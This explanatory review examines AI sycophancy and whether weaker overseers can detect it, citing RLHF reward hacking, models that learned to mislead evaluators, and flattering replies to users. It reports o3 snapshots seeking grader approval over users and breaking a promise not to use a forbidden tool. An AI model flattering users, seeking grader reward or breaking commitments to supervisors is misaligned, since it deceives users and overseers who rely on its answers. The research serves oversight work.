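# Can Weaker Overseers Detect When a Stronger Model Is Telling Them What They Want to Hear?

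## What separates telling overseers what they want to hear from agreeing with them?

In AI research, sycophancy is a language model's tendency to shift its answers towards what the user believes or wants to hear. This is a problem for oversight because people often ask language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, about things they could not settle themselves, such as a legal question or a fault in a piece of code. An *overseer* is the person or weaker model that must judge a stronger model's output. The *ground truth* is the correct answer, which researchers running an experiment know and the overseer does not. When the model agrees with a view the overseer has stated, the view may be right, but the model may also be agreeing because training rewarded it for doing so.

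The suspicion that a model is telling overseers what they want to hear comes from a common training method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People rate or compare a model's answers. Developers then train another model, the *reward model*, to predict those ratings, and adjust the original model so that its answers earn higher predicted ratings. Whether an answer is true affects its rating only to the extent that raters notice, and raters may like hearing that they are right.

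A conversation from 2025 shows how hard it is for an overseer to tell flattery from agreement. Allan Brooks asked ChatGPT about the number pi and ended up developing a mathematical theory with it. ChatGPT called his vague idea about "temporal math" revolutionary. Eight hours in, Brooks asked whether he sounded delusional, and ChatGPT replied that he was "not even remotely crazy", according to DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*. When he pointed out that he had not graduated from high school, ChatGPT answered that Leonardo da Vinci had no formal education either, Toronto Life reports. Brooks asked for an honest opinion more than 50 times, according to Futurism.

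ChatGPT's reply was good evidence for Brooks's theory only if ChatGPT would have answered differently had the theory been worthless. Brooks could not find that out, because he could not judge the mathematics. Asking again did not help, since every new answer was open to the same doubt. It is easier to test whether ChatGPT would have given the same verdict to someone who showed no attachment to the theory. Researchers base their definition of sycophancy on this comparison.

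### The counterfactual definition

P(agree | question, stated view) is the probability that a model gives the overseer's answer after the overseer has stated it. P(agree | question alone) is the probability that the model gives that answer when the overseer has stated nothing. The difference between the two is the effect of stating the view. *Genuine agreement* is agreement that the model would have given without hearing the overseer's view.

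*THESIS-MoE* (Hassani, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) defines sycophancy as a change of answer caused by a stated belief, and measures it by writing each test question once with an opinion in it and once without. *SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) argues that the usual definition is causal even where researchers treat it as a description, because calling an answer sycophantic implies that the same model, given the same content, would have answered differently if the user had taken another stance. A stated view can itself be evidence, so *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) counts as sycophancy only the weight that a claim receives beyond what its support warrants.

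Suppose a model agrees 90 times in 100 when the user states a view and 60 times in 100 when the user states none. Suppose also that stating the view never turns an agreement into a disagreement. Then the 60 cases in which the model would have agreed anyway are all among the 90, and the other 30 agreements exist only because of the view:

(0.90 − 0.60) / 0.90 = 1/3

A third of the agreements are due to the stated view. The formula comes from the study of causation in medicine and law. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, call this quantity the probability of necessity, which is the probability that an outcome would not have occurred without its supposed cause, given that both occurred. Epidemiologists use it to ask how likely it is that a patient who was exposed to a toxin and fell ill would have stayed well without the exposure.

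The result depends on two assumptions. One is that the experimenter decides when to include the view, independently of anything else that might affect the answer. The calculation could mislead if applied to logs of ordinary conversations, because people may be more likely to state a view when they have good grounds for it, and the model may agree more often for that reason. The other is that stating a view never moves the model's answer away from it, which can fail. Bhalla and Gligorić found that Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, leaned slightly away from the user's stance on contentious yes-or-no questions, and more so when the user sounded certain.

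If showing the model an overseer's view sometimes stops it from agreeing when it otherwise would have, we can't calculate exactly what share of its agreements the view caused, but Tian and Pearl's bounds put the share between 1/3 and 4/9. The upper bound is 4/9 because the model does not agree in 40 of 100 cases when it is shown no view, so the view can have caused at most 40 of the 90 agreements.

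These figures can't show whether the overseer's view changed the model's answer in a particular conversation. In all 90 transcripts the model agrees after seeing a view, and none shows what it would have answered otherwise. Someone who has one of the 90, and who can rule out backfiring, knows only that there is a two-in-three chance the model would have agreed anyway. That probability doesn't show whether the answer is true, since a model can sincerely share the overseer's mistake. Unlike epidemiologists, who cannot rerun a patient's life without the toxin, testers can ask the model the same question again and leave the view out.

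*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) instead labels an agreement genuine if the user's claim is correct and sycophantic if it is wrong. In the paper's example, a user believes that 18 − 12 = 5, and the model repeats the 5. The paper analyzes only questions that the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt. On those questions the two definitions mostly agree, because a model that repeats the 5 would otherwise have answered 6. They can differ when the model is unsure. If an uncertain model switches to the user's answer and the user happens to be right, the truth-based label is "genuine agreement", even though the model would have answered differently without the user's opinion. Overseers most need help with questions like these, and they can't apply the truth-based label themselves because they don't know the correct answer.

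### Factual, opinion and social sycophancy

Dictionary entries collected in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) describe a sycophant as someone who praises powerful people insincerely in the hope of gaining from it. Researchers on language models mostly leave out this motive. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) does so because experiments can rarely observe intent. Without the motive, the term covers a broad family of behaviours, and *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues) counted five different ways of measuring it. When Ye and colleagues surveyed 106 experts, 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem, but individual experts differed widely over which behaviours count as sycophancy. The reliability of a single expert's ratings was 0.18, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

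For an overseer, the useful way to divide sycophancy is by whether a right answer exists. *Factual sycophancy* concerns claims that someone could check, such as a sum or the cause of a software fault. Researchers have studied this kind most. Of the 70 papers that Ye and colleagues reviewed, 44 covered models that openly give up a correct answer in favour of a user's error.

*Opinion sycophancy* is fitting answers about politics, taste or contested moral questions to the user's views, for example by recommending policies that match the user's stated party. These questions have no ground truth to check the answer against, but the counterfactual definition still applies, because a tester can state opposite opinions and see whether the answer changes to match.

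*Social sycophancy* is the affirmation of a person's conduct or self-image. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, base the idea on sociologist Erving Goffman's notion of "face", the image of themselves that people want others to uphold. Social sycophancy usually has no ground truth either, so they looked for contradictions. They took 1,591 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, all by posters the forum had judged not at fault, and had a model rewrite each story from the other party's side. On average, the 11 models they tested told both parties that they were not at fault in 48% of the conflicts. A model applying any consistent moral standard would have sided with one of them. But a real user tells only one side and sees only one verdict, so unlike the researchers, they can't see the contradiction.

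A model that resists one kind of sycophancy may still show another. Ye and colleagues point out that Google's Gemini was the most sycophantic model on a benchmark of factual rebuttals and the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT. The reply to Brooks combined both kinds by reassuring him about his state of mind and, by implication, his mathematics.

*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an answer is sycophantic only if three conditions all hold: the user gives a cue, the answer shifts towards it, and the answer loses some of its grounding in evidence, its caveats or its corrections as a result. Warmth, agreement or a factual error is not enough by itself. The definition is useful because it covers answers that contain no false sentence but leave out what the user would not like to read. Non-experts would struggle to apply it to such answers, because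 they would need to know what a complete answer contains to notice the omission.

### Pandering and persuasion

The word "sycophant" has been applied to AI systems since at least September 2021, when Ajeya Cotra published the essay *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*. Cotra asks the reader to imagine an eight-year-old who inherits a company worth $1 trillion and must hire an adult to run it, without résumés or references. Some applicants are "saints", who want to help; some are "sycophants", who will do whatever pleases the child in the short term; and some are "schemers", who behave well until they have the job and then pursue their own plans. The child stands for people training a powerful model, who likewise can observe only how it behaves.

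Cotra then describes several hiring tests the child could try, two of which fail in different ways. In one, the child asks every candidate to explain a strategy and picks the explanation that makes the most sense. The winner may have a terrible strategy that sounded good. The child had no opinion about strategy beforehand and formed one from the explanation. This is *persuasion*, where the model makes a wrong answer convincing. In the other test, the child shows how an eight-year-old would run the company and hires whoever decides most similarly. The winner then runs the company as an eight-year-old would, and it probably fails. This is *pandering*, or sycophancy, where the model fits its answer to the view the overseer already holds.

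Cotra calls both winners sycophants, and one model can do both, but the two behaviors need different measurements. Many experiments on oversight report a *false positive rate*, the share of wrong answers that the overseer accepts as correct. If a judge reads 50 wrong answers and accepts 20, the rate is 40%. But the judge may never have told the model a view, in which case the cause is persuasion or plain error, not pandering. The rate also doesn't count pandering to an overseer who happens to be right, and nobody can calculate it for opinions. A method that lowers the rate helps overseers catch wrong answers, but to find out whether it helps them catch pandering, an experimenter has to vary what the overseer believes or appears to want.

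### What an expert can check and a non-expert cannot

Expertise helps because overseers can compare the answer with what they already know. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 undergraduates to repair two small machine-learning programs with planted errors. Each student worked with two chatbots, one of them instructed to validate whatever the student believed. When a student's diagnosis was mistaken, the validating chatbot would reply along the lines of "Absolutely, your insight is well-founded", while the other would offer to correct some misconceptions.

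One of the planted errors was a data set with ten times as many examples of one class as of the other. Students could check either reply against this imbalance only if they had spotted it. Otherwise, they had to judge the replies by how fluent they sounded and how well they matched the students' own hunches, which a sycophantic reply is designed to match. One participant said that errors are easy to identify for people who know the field, and added, "I can't really tell if they were giving me wrong info". Familiarity with machine learning did not predict which students noticed the sycophancy, but all 24 were learners, so the study compared only novices with slightly better-informed novices.

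An obvious remedy is to train the model on questions that the overseer can check and hope that its honesty carries over to the rest. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a December report from the Alignment Research Center, examines this hope using an imagined AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of cameras and machinery. The system predicts what the cameras will show after each possible plan, and some plans would let a thief take the diamond while the cameras still appear to show it in place. The developers add a component, the "reporter", that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there, and train it on simple cases where people are sure of the answer.

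Two different reporters would pass this training. The "direct translator" translates what the system has inferred about the vault into human terms. The "human simulator" predicts what a person would believe after watching the video and reports that. As long as people judge the training cases correctly, the two give identical answers, and no score based on those answers can tell them apart. Their answers differ when a plan is too complicated for people to follow. If someone has stolen the diamond and tampered with the camera to hide the theft, the direct translator reports the theft, while the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

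Unlike the cases above, the human simulator can pander even when the overseer states no view. It answers with what the overseer would come to believe, so leaving the overseer's opinion out of the question might change nothing. Christiano and colleagues constructed a hypothetical case in which the training could fail, but they trained no actual system, so their result shows that the failure is possible without estimating how often it would occur. They say it is not obvious which reporter ordinary training would find, but mistakes in the training labels would favor the human simulator, because it copies them and scores full marks while the direct translator loses points for being right.

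## Why would a model trained by a weaker overseer learn to please it?

Whether real training pushes models towards Christiano and colleagues' human simulator, which reports what people would believe, depends on which answers it rewards.

### Correctness, ratings and the proxy

Developers would ideally reward a model for being right. When they can't check whether an answer is right, they use human ratings instead. People can't rate every answer a model produces in training, so developers use a proxy, usually a reward model's prediction of the human rating. Training therefore directly raises only the proxy score, and affects human ratings and correctness only indirectly.

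RLHF usually also penalizes the model for moving away from its original behavior. If β is the strength of that penalty, the ideal result of training is

trained probability = original probability × exp(reward/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities of all the answers add up to 1. The smaller β is, the harder training pushes towards high-reward answers.

Suppose a user states a false belief, and the original model corrects the user 70% of the time and agrees 30% of the time. The correction scores 1 for correctness and the agreement scores 0. Human raters slightly prefer the correction, rating it 0.6 and the agreement 0.5. But the reward model has learned from many conversations in which the user was right and agreement earned high ratings, so it gives the correction 0.5 and the agreement 0.7. The table shows how often the model would agree with the false belief after training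 on each reward.

| β | Trained on correctness | Trained on human ratings | Trained on the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 14% | 28% | 34% |
| 0.1 | under 0.1% | 14% | 76% |
| 0.05 | under 0.1% | 5% | 96% |

Training on the proxy with β at 0.05 raises the average proxy score from 0.56 to 0.69, but lowers the average human rating from 0.57 to 0.50 and the share of correct answers from 70% to 4%. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, which means raising the score without doing the task it was meant to measure. The damage is so large because training multiplies the odds of agreeing rather than correcting by exp(gap/β), where the gap is the proxy's score for agreeing minus its score for correcting. When β is 0.05, a gap of 0.2 multiplies the odds by 55. If the proxy had scored the correction slightly higher than the agreement, the same training would have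 made the model more honest.

### What raters reward

Much of the later research on the causes of sycophancy starts from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2024), which first appeared in October 2023. The paper tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and found sycophancy in all of them. When a user challenged a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. The accuracy of Meta's LLaMA 2 fell by up to 27% when a user hesitantly suggested a wrong answer.

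To test whether human ratings could teach a model to please people, researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers from a data set in which people had chosen the more helpful answer in each pair. GPT-4 labeled how the two answers differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, politeness and whether the answer matched the user's beliefs. A statistical model using these labels correctly predicted people's choices for 71.3% of the pairs held back for testing. With everything else equal, a single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by at most about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features. The raters also favored truthful answers, but agreeing with the user gave an answer a small additional advantage.

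Sharma and colleagues then tested how often evaluators prefer convincing false answers to true ones. They collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that the sun looks yellow from space, and generated persuasive answers that endorsed them. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the sycophantic answer higher than a bare correction, such as "Actually, that doesn't seem right to me," 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the user's mistake higher than the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also usually preferred the explained correction, though less often for harder misconceptions.

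These crowdworkers were judging conversations in which someone else had stated the misconception. Their errors show that non-experts can fall for a persuasive falsehood, but not whether people reward answers for confirming their own views. Sharma and colleagues point this out, and expected independent raters to be more reliable than the users themselves.

Optimizing against the reward model had mixed effects. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model to produce answers that score well, made Claude 2 more likely to tailor its feedback to the user's tastes and to repeat the user's mistakes. Sharma and colleagues also used the reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from another model. When it had more answers to choose from, the ones it picked were less likely to repeat the user's mistakes or agree with the user's wrong guesses. An appendix to the preprint, *Towards Understanding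 Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), repeats the reinforcement learning analysis with a different reward model. In that analysis, tailored feedback and agreement with users' wrong guesses increased, but the repetition of users' mistakes showed no clear trend.

A newer study of human ratings, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), finds a weaker preference for agreement. It examined three data sets, including the one that Sharma and colleagues used. In that data set, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the other in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on anonymous models, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which has annotators from five countries. It was often largest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate.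 But in Chatbot Arena, the gap was 23.4 points when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims.

A reward model trained on many valid claims may learn to reward agreement in general, even when the claim is wrong. The imaginary proxy in the table makes this mistake. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest this could happen but did not test it by training a model on the human data.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained models on scores from AI judges, which increasingly replace human raters. They asked Claude Opus to write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that avoid contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". A small Llama model trained to score well on 20 such values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases on average, against 36.9% when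 the instructions favored the opposite values. The researchers had picked these 20 values because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, and among randomly chosen values, some increased it and others reduced it. The experiment shows that an AI judge's scores can reward pandering that no human rater asked for, but not how often developers make this mistake.

### When optimization amplifies agreement

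The table assumed only two possible answers. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the condition for a model with many. When a prompt contains a false claim, each of the original model's possible answers either agrees with the claim or corrects the user. Training makes agreement more common exactly when the average of exp(reward/β), weighted by the answers' original probabilities, is higher among the agreeing answers than among the correcting ones.

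If training pushes only gently, this amounts to comparing the groups' average rewards. Under stronger training, the exponential gives most of the weight to the highest-scoring answers, so a few unusually appealing sycophantic answers can make agreement more common even though corrections score better on average. The size of the change also depends on p(1 − p), where p is the original probability of agreeing, so a model that almost never accepts the false claim initially has little sycophancy to amplify.

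In the most common type of reward model, which is trained on raters' comparisons, the difference between two answers' scores equals the log-odds that a rater prefers one to the other. Whether the reward favors agreement depends on the average of these log-odds over all pairs of an agreeing and a correcting answer, not just on which answer is preferred more often. Suppose raters prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where the correction is outstanding. The average is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60 ≈ −0.09, so the reward slightly favors correction even though raters prefer the agreeing answer in most pairs.

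Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because a rater who shares the misconception in the prompt will prefer answers that confirm it. They have not tested this. If they are right, overseers who rate answers to their own questions are the most likely to train a model to pander to them.

To see how common the problem is, they added a user's wrong belief to factual questions and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. They also sampled several answers to each prompt from a model and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from a larger sample increased sycophancy on prompts where agreeing answers had the higher average score and reduced it on the others. The same training method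 can thus make a model more honest on most questions and more sycophantic on a large minority, and an average over all questions would not show this.

The theory also suggests subtracting a penalty from the reward for agreeing answers. In the two-answer example, a penalty of 0.2 cancels the gap, so the trained model agrees 30% of the time, as it did before training. The penalty doesn't reduce that original 30%, and it applies only to prompts in which the user is wrong. A weaker overseer often doesn't know which prompts those are. Shapira and colleagues also assumed unlimited rating data and perfect optimization, and did not train a model with the penalty.

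### Sycophancy without a reward for agreement

In *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, Cheng and Reshidi (2026) show that a company could have reason to make its AI sycophantic even if nobody rewards agreement. In their economic model, the company advertises how accurate its AI is, but the AI may be less accurate on the user's topic. The user doesn't know, and judges from the AI's answers. The company wants the user to be as confident as possible that the AI is as good as advertised.

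Cheng and Reshidi measure accuracy by *precision*, the weight between 0 and 1 that an AI's best estimate puts on its own evidence rather than on the user's prior expectation. Suppose a user expects a tax bill of $10,000 and the AI's evidence points to $30,000. With a precision of 0.5, the AI's honest estimate is $20,000. An AI with an advertised precision of 0.8 would have answered $26,000 on the same evidence. Because more accurate AIs give answers further from what the user expects, a less accurate one can look better by moving its answers further too, which Cheng and Reshidi call exaggeration. A sycophantic answer is closer to the user's expectation than the AI's own estimate is.

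The company chooses a rule for turning the AI's estimates into answers. The best rule minimizes a loss with three parts, each averaged over all the answers the AI might give:

loss = mismatch + D × (chance of a check) + (chance of a check) × (distortion)² / 2v

The mismatch measures how much the overall spread of the AI's answers differs from the spread an AI as good as advertised would produce. D is the reputation the AI loses when the user looks up the truth, even if its answer was honest, because a less accurate AI tends to be further off. The last part is the extra loss from moving the answer away from the AI's honest estimate, where v is the uncertainty an AI as good as advertised would still have.

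D depends only on the two precisions. After taking its evidence into account, an AI with precision 0.5 still has half of the original uncertainty, while one with precision 0.8 has a fifth, which makes a ratio of 2.5. The cost of one check is then

D = ½ × (2.5 − 1 − ln 2.5) ≈ 0.29

This is the average fall in the user's log-odds that the AI is as good as advertised. A fall of this size would take a user from even odds to about 43%.

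If the user checks every answer with the same probability, the company can't reduce the number of checks by changing what the AI answers. The company's best rule is always to exaggerate. With no checks, the AI with precision 0.5 should stretch its answer's distance from the user's expectation by a factor of 1.26 and report a tax bill of about $22,600. If the user checks everything, the factor falls to 1.09 and the answer to about $20,900. The factor never reaches 1, because a tiny exaggeration makes the AI look noticeably more accurate while adding almost nothing to the squared distortion.

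The result can reverse if the user checks surprising answers more often. The user is then less likely to check an answer near $10,000, and if checking rises steeply enough with surprise, the company's best rule moves some answers towards what the user already believes. In one of Cheng and Reshidi's examples, the AI has a precision of 0.3 and the company advertises 0.97. The user never checks an answer that exactly matches expectations and checks very surprising ones about a quarter of the time. The best rule is then sycophantic for about 85% of the AI's estimates. If the user instead checked a quarter of all answers regardless of surprise, the best rule would exaggerate every estimate by 19%.

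The argument requires the company to commit in advance to a rule that the user knows. Companies do fix much of a model's behavior during training, so the commitment is plausible, but users rarely know how a company has shaped its model's answers. Cheng and Reshidi also assume that users update their beliefs by the laws of probability, that a check reveals the exact truth, and that the AI knows what the user expects. They present no evidence that any company reasons this way. Still, their result suggests that overseers who have time to check only some answers, and check only the surprising ones, give the company a reason to make its model agreeable. Checking welcome answers just as often would remove that reason, although some exaggeration would remain under Cheng and Reshidi's assumptions.

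### Whether models learn to please the grader

So far a model has pleased its overseer simply because training made certain answers more likely. A more capable model might work out what gets a high score from the *grader*, the process that scores its answers, and aim for that directly. On most tasks nobody could tell that it was doing this, because the grader rewards what the developers intended.

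In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed what models believed about their graders to test whether the models followed the graders' preferences or the users'. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers. One copy read that graders preferred one style of computer code and users preferred another, while the other copy read the reverse. If the two copies wrote code differently, the difference showed whose preferences the model followed. They didn't put the preferences in the prompt because the model might have disbelieved them or recognized a test.

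They first tried the method on models they had deliberately trained to please graders, users or OpenAI's leadership. It mostly identified which of these each model had been trained to please, although the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests.

They then applied it to four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model, taken during reinforcement learning that aimed to improve its abilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later snapshots sided more strongly with the grader against users and against OpenAI's leadership. When the documents described a conflict between users and the leadership, the balance changed comparatively little. Højmark and colleagues concluded that neither better absorption of the documents nor longer reasoning explained the trend.

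In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a file-editing tool, and then needed that tool to finish its task. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who demand honesty. The other described a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who demand that the task be finished. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

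| Snapshot of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late snapshot was more honest than the earlier one when the documents described a grader that rewards honesty, but much less honest when they didn't. Someone who tested it only with documents describing such a grader would have concluded that training had improved it.

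Training models to cheat on their tests strengthened their tendency to shift towards the grader's preferred code style. The average shift rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model.

The grader in these experiments was an automated code scorer, and pleasing it often meant going against the user. A model that aims to please its grader would flatter a user only where it expected the grader to reward flattery. Graders built on users' reactions may reward it. OpenAI withdrew a sycophantic ChatGPT update in 2025 and partly blamed the way it had weighted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Højmark and colleagues studied snapshots that had not been through safety training, so their percentages don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released.

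### Sycophancy before RLHF

If human ratings were the main cause of sycophancy, models should show little of it before developers train them on ratings. Developers usually begin with *pretraining*, in which a model learns to predict text. This produces a base model. The second stage is *supervised fine-tuning*, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. The third is *preference training*, which uses comparisons between answers and includes RLHF.

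*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy after each training stage in three small models whose intermediate versions are public. Three tests per model gave nine comparisons. After supervised fine-tuning, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. On the ELEPHANT test of social sycophancy, for example, Tülu 3 scored 47.5% as a base model, 74.5% after supervised fine-tuning, and 73.7% after preference training.

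These results don't rule out human ratings as an earlier cause. Other models wrote many of the example answers, and those models had already gone through preference training. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't trace this influence.

Sycophancy can pass from one model to another. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, studied OLMo 3, one of the models that Yang and colleagues had tested. After preference training, it abandoned correct answers 32% of the time when the user objected, up from 12%. In much of the training data, the preferred answers came from a large model and the rejected ones from a small model of the same family. The large model was 22.5 times as likely as the small one to give in to objections. Yet the data contained no examples of a model giving in, and no human had chosen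 the more agreeable answer. When the researchers trained OLMo 3 on this part of the data with the labels reversed, the rate fell to 0.6%.

On a different pushback test, Yang and colleagues found that the same stage raised OLMo 3's score only from 60.5% to 63.8%, so how much preference training seems to matter depends heavily on the test. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) explains part of the disagreement by separating two behaviors across 13 versions of open models. Every base model already shifted towards an answer that somebody suggested in the prompt, and generally gave more weight to a professor than to an unreliable stranger. But when the user objected to an answer without giving a reason, the base models mostly kept it, while every later version gave in more often than its base model did. This increase was already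 present after supervised fine-tuning.

Yao and colleagues also found that later training makes models more certain of their answers. A suggestion in the prompt then changes fewer answers, even when it moves the model's probabilities as much as before. Someone who counted only changed answers would wrongly conclude that the model had become less open to influence.

Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed 30 open models through 741 versions, using moral questions. In most models, yielding to the user appeared before supervised fine-tuning and preference training, which then raised or lowered it. This seems to conflict with the finding that base models mostly stand by their answers, but Huang and Cai wrote the model's first answer themselves, while Yao and colleagues let each model choose its own. Some developers also now include instructions and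 answers late in pretraining, and in OLMo 3, yielding increased sharply when they did.

Huang and Cai could predict little from the base model about which questions a finished model would yield on most, but they could predict a great deal from the version that had just completed preference training. Two models built on the same base, with similar average scores, can therefore pander on different questions.

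Ratings that favor agreement are thus one of several causes of sycophancy, and often not the main one in the small open models that researchers can study at each stage of training. Preference training still matters because it can add to the sycophancy a model already has and helps determine where it appears. Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, and Sharma and colleagues noted that training did not remove the sycophancy, as it should have if the reward model had strongly penalized it. Removing the bias from human ratings would therefore not be enough to make a model's agreement trustworthy.

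## Do people notice on their own when a model is flattering or misleading them?

A model inclined to please its overseer does less damage if the overseer notices. Without any special method, people are good at spotting blatant flattery in an answer's tone but much worse at spotting mistakes, especially after training has rewarded the model for winning approval.

### Wrong answers that became more convincing

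In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how well people could judge a model's answers to two tasks with known correct answers, before and after the model was trained with RLHF.

In the reading task, a model received a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and a question with two possible answers, then chose an answer and wrote an argument for it. The researchers hired 35 evaluators through the freelancing site Upwork, most of them teachers, writers, editors or college students. The evaluators could consult the passage but had only three minutes to decide which answer was right, not enough time to read the whole passage at an ordinary speed.

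In the programming task, a model wrote a Python program to solve an algorithmic problem. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether each program worked, and they could run it on their own test cases. A program counted as correct only if it passed every official test, and each problem had 34 official tests on average.

Wen and colleagues trained two versions of the reading model. One used a task-specific reward model trained on people's judgments of arguments about such passages, and the other used a general reward model trained on votes in Chatbot Arena. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model for code, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest official tests. They chose this rule because students in a pilot study had mostly relied on two or three simple tests of their own.

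In all three cases, RLHF barely improved the share of correct answers. The table shows what happened to people's judgments of them.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Share of judgments that were wrong, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

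The false positive rate covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the two rates are measured on the same questions. After the model was trained with the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance. Their errors also rose by more than their approval did. Since the model's correctness hardly changed, they must have rejected more right answers as well as accepted more wrong ones.

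Carelessness doesn't explain the result. Evaluators earned more for correct judgments and didn't know which version of the model they were judging. The students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, 558 seconds versus 540, and wrote slightly more tests. Error rates rose for nine of the ten students and for more than 70% of the evaluators on the reading task. Wen and colleagues had also dismissed applicants who blindly agreed with the model during practice, so the remaining evaluators were probably more skeptical than average.

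The trained reading model was better at inventing evidence and at sticking to one line of argument. Before RLHF, an argument might switch from defending one answer to defending the other, which exposed the mistake. The trained programming model wrote more tangled code, so the students had to rely on tests instead of following the logic. In one case, the earlier model's program passed 58.1% of the official tests, and its clear layout let the evaluator spot a missing condition. The trained model's program passed only 32.6%, but the evaluator couldn't follow it, so they wrote three tests and accepted the program when it passed them all.

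To test whether the flawed rewards were to blame, Wen and colleagues trained more models, rewarding only right answers and programs that passed every official test. On a subset of 160 questions, these models became more accurate, while approval rose only slightly or fell. The false positive rate rose far less than it had with the flawed rewards. This is good evidence that the flawed reward was responsible in the programming task, but the reading result is less clear because the correctness reward ignored the models' arguments. The arguments stayed unconvincing, and evaluators often answered that they were unsure. The experiment doesn't show what would happen if the reward accurately measured the quality of the arguments.

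The models were tiny by current standards, with only 7 billion parameters. The evaluators also worked under time pressure, and Wen and colleagues didn't test whether experts or people with more time would have done better. In the programming task, the reward checked much the same shallow things as the students did, which made it likely that the students would be fooled. But the reward was a reasonable imitation of human judgment. Its correlation with the students' verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between two students' verdicts.

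No evaluator told the model what they believed, so the study measures persuasion rather than pandering. It shows that ordinary training can make a model's mistakes harder to see, even when nobody instructs the model to mislead. Sharma and colleagues did give such instructions in their test with human readers. An overseer who couldn't find these mistakes would be no more likely to find them in an answer that also confirmed the overseer's opinion.

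### An adviser that takes the user's side

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, March 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied people whom an AI agreed with. They ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States.

In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts taken from the Reddit forum that ELEPHANT also used. Forum members had judged each poster to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had sided with the poster. Participants read a reply that either approved of their conduct or agreed with the forum. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight turns. The model had hidden instructions to treat the person's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

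People who received approval felt more in the right than those who received criticism, by 25% in the live chats and by 43% and 62% in the imagined conflicts. They were also less willing to apologize or make amends. Yet they rated the replies 9–15% higher in quality. In the live chats, they rated the AI 8% higher for competence and reliability and 9% higher for integrity, and were 13% more inclined to use it again.

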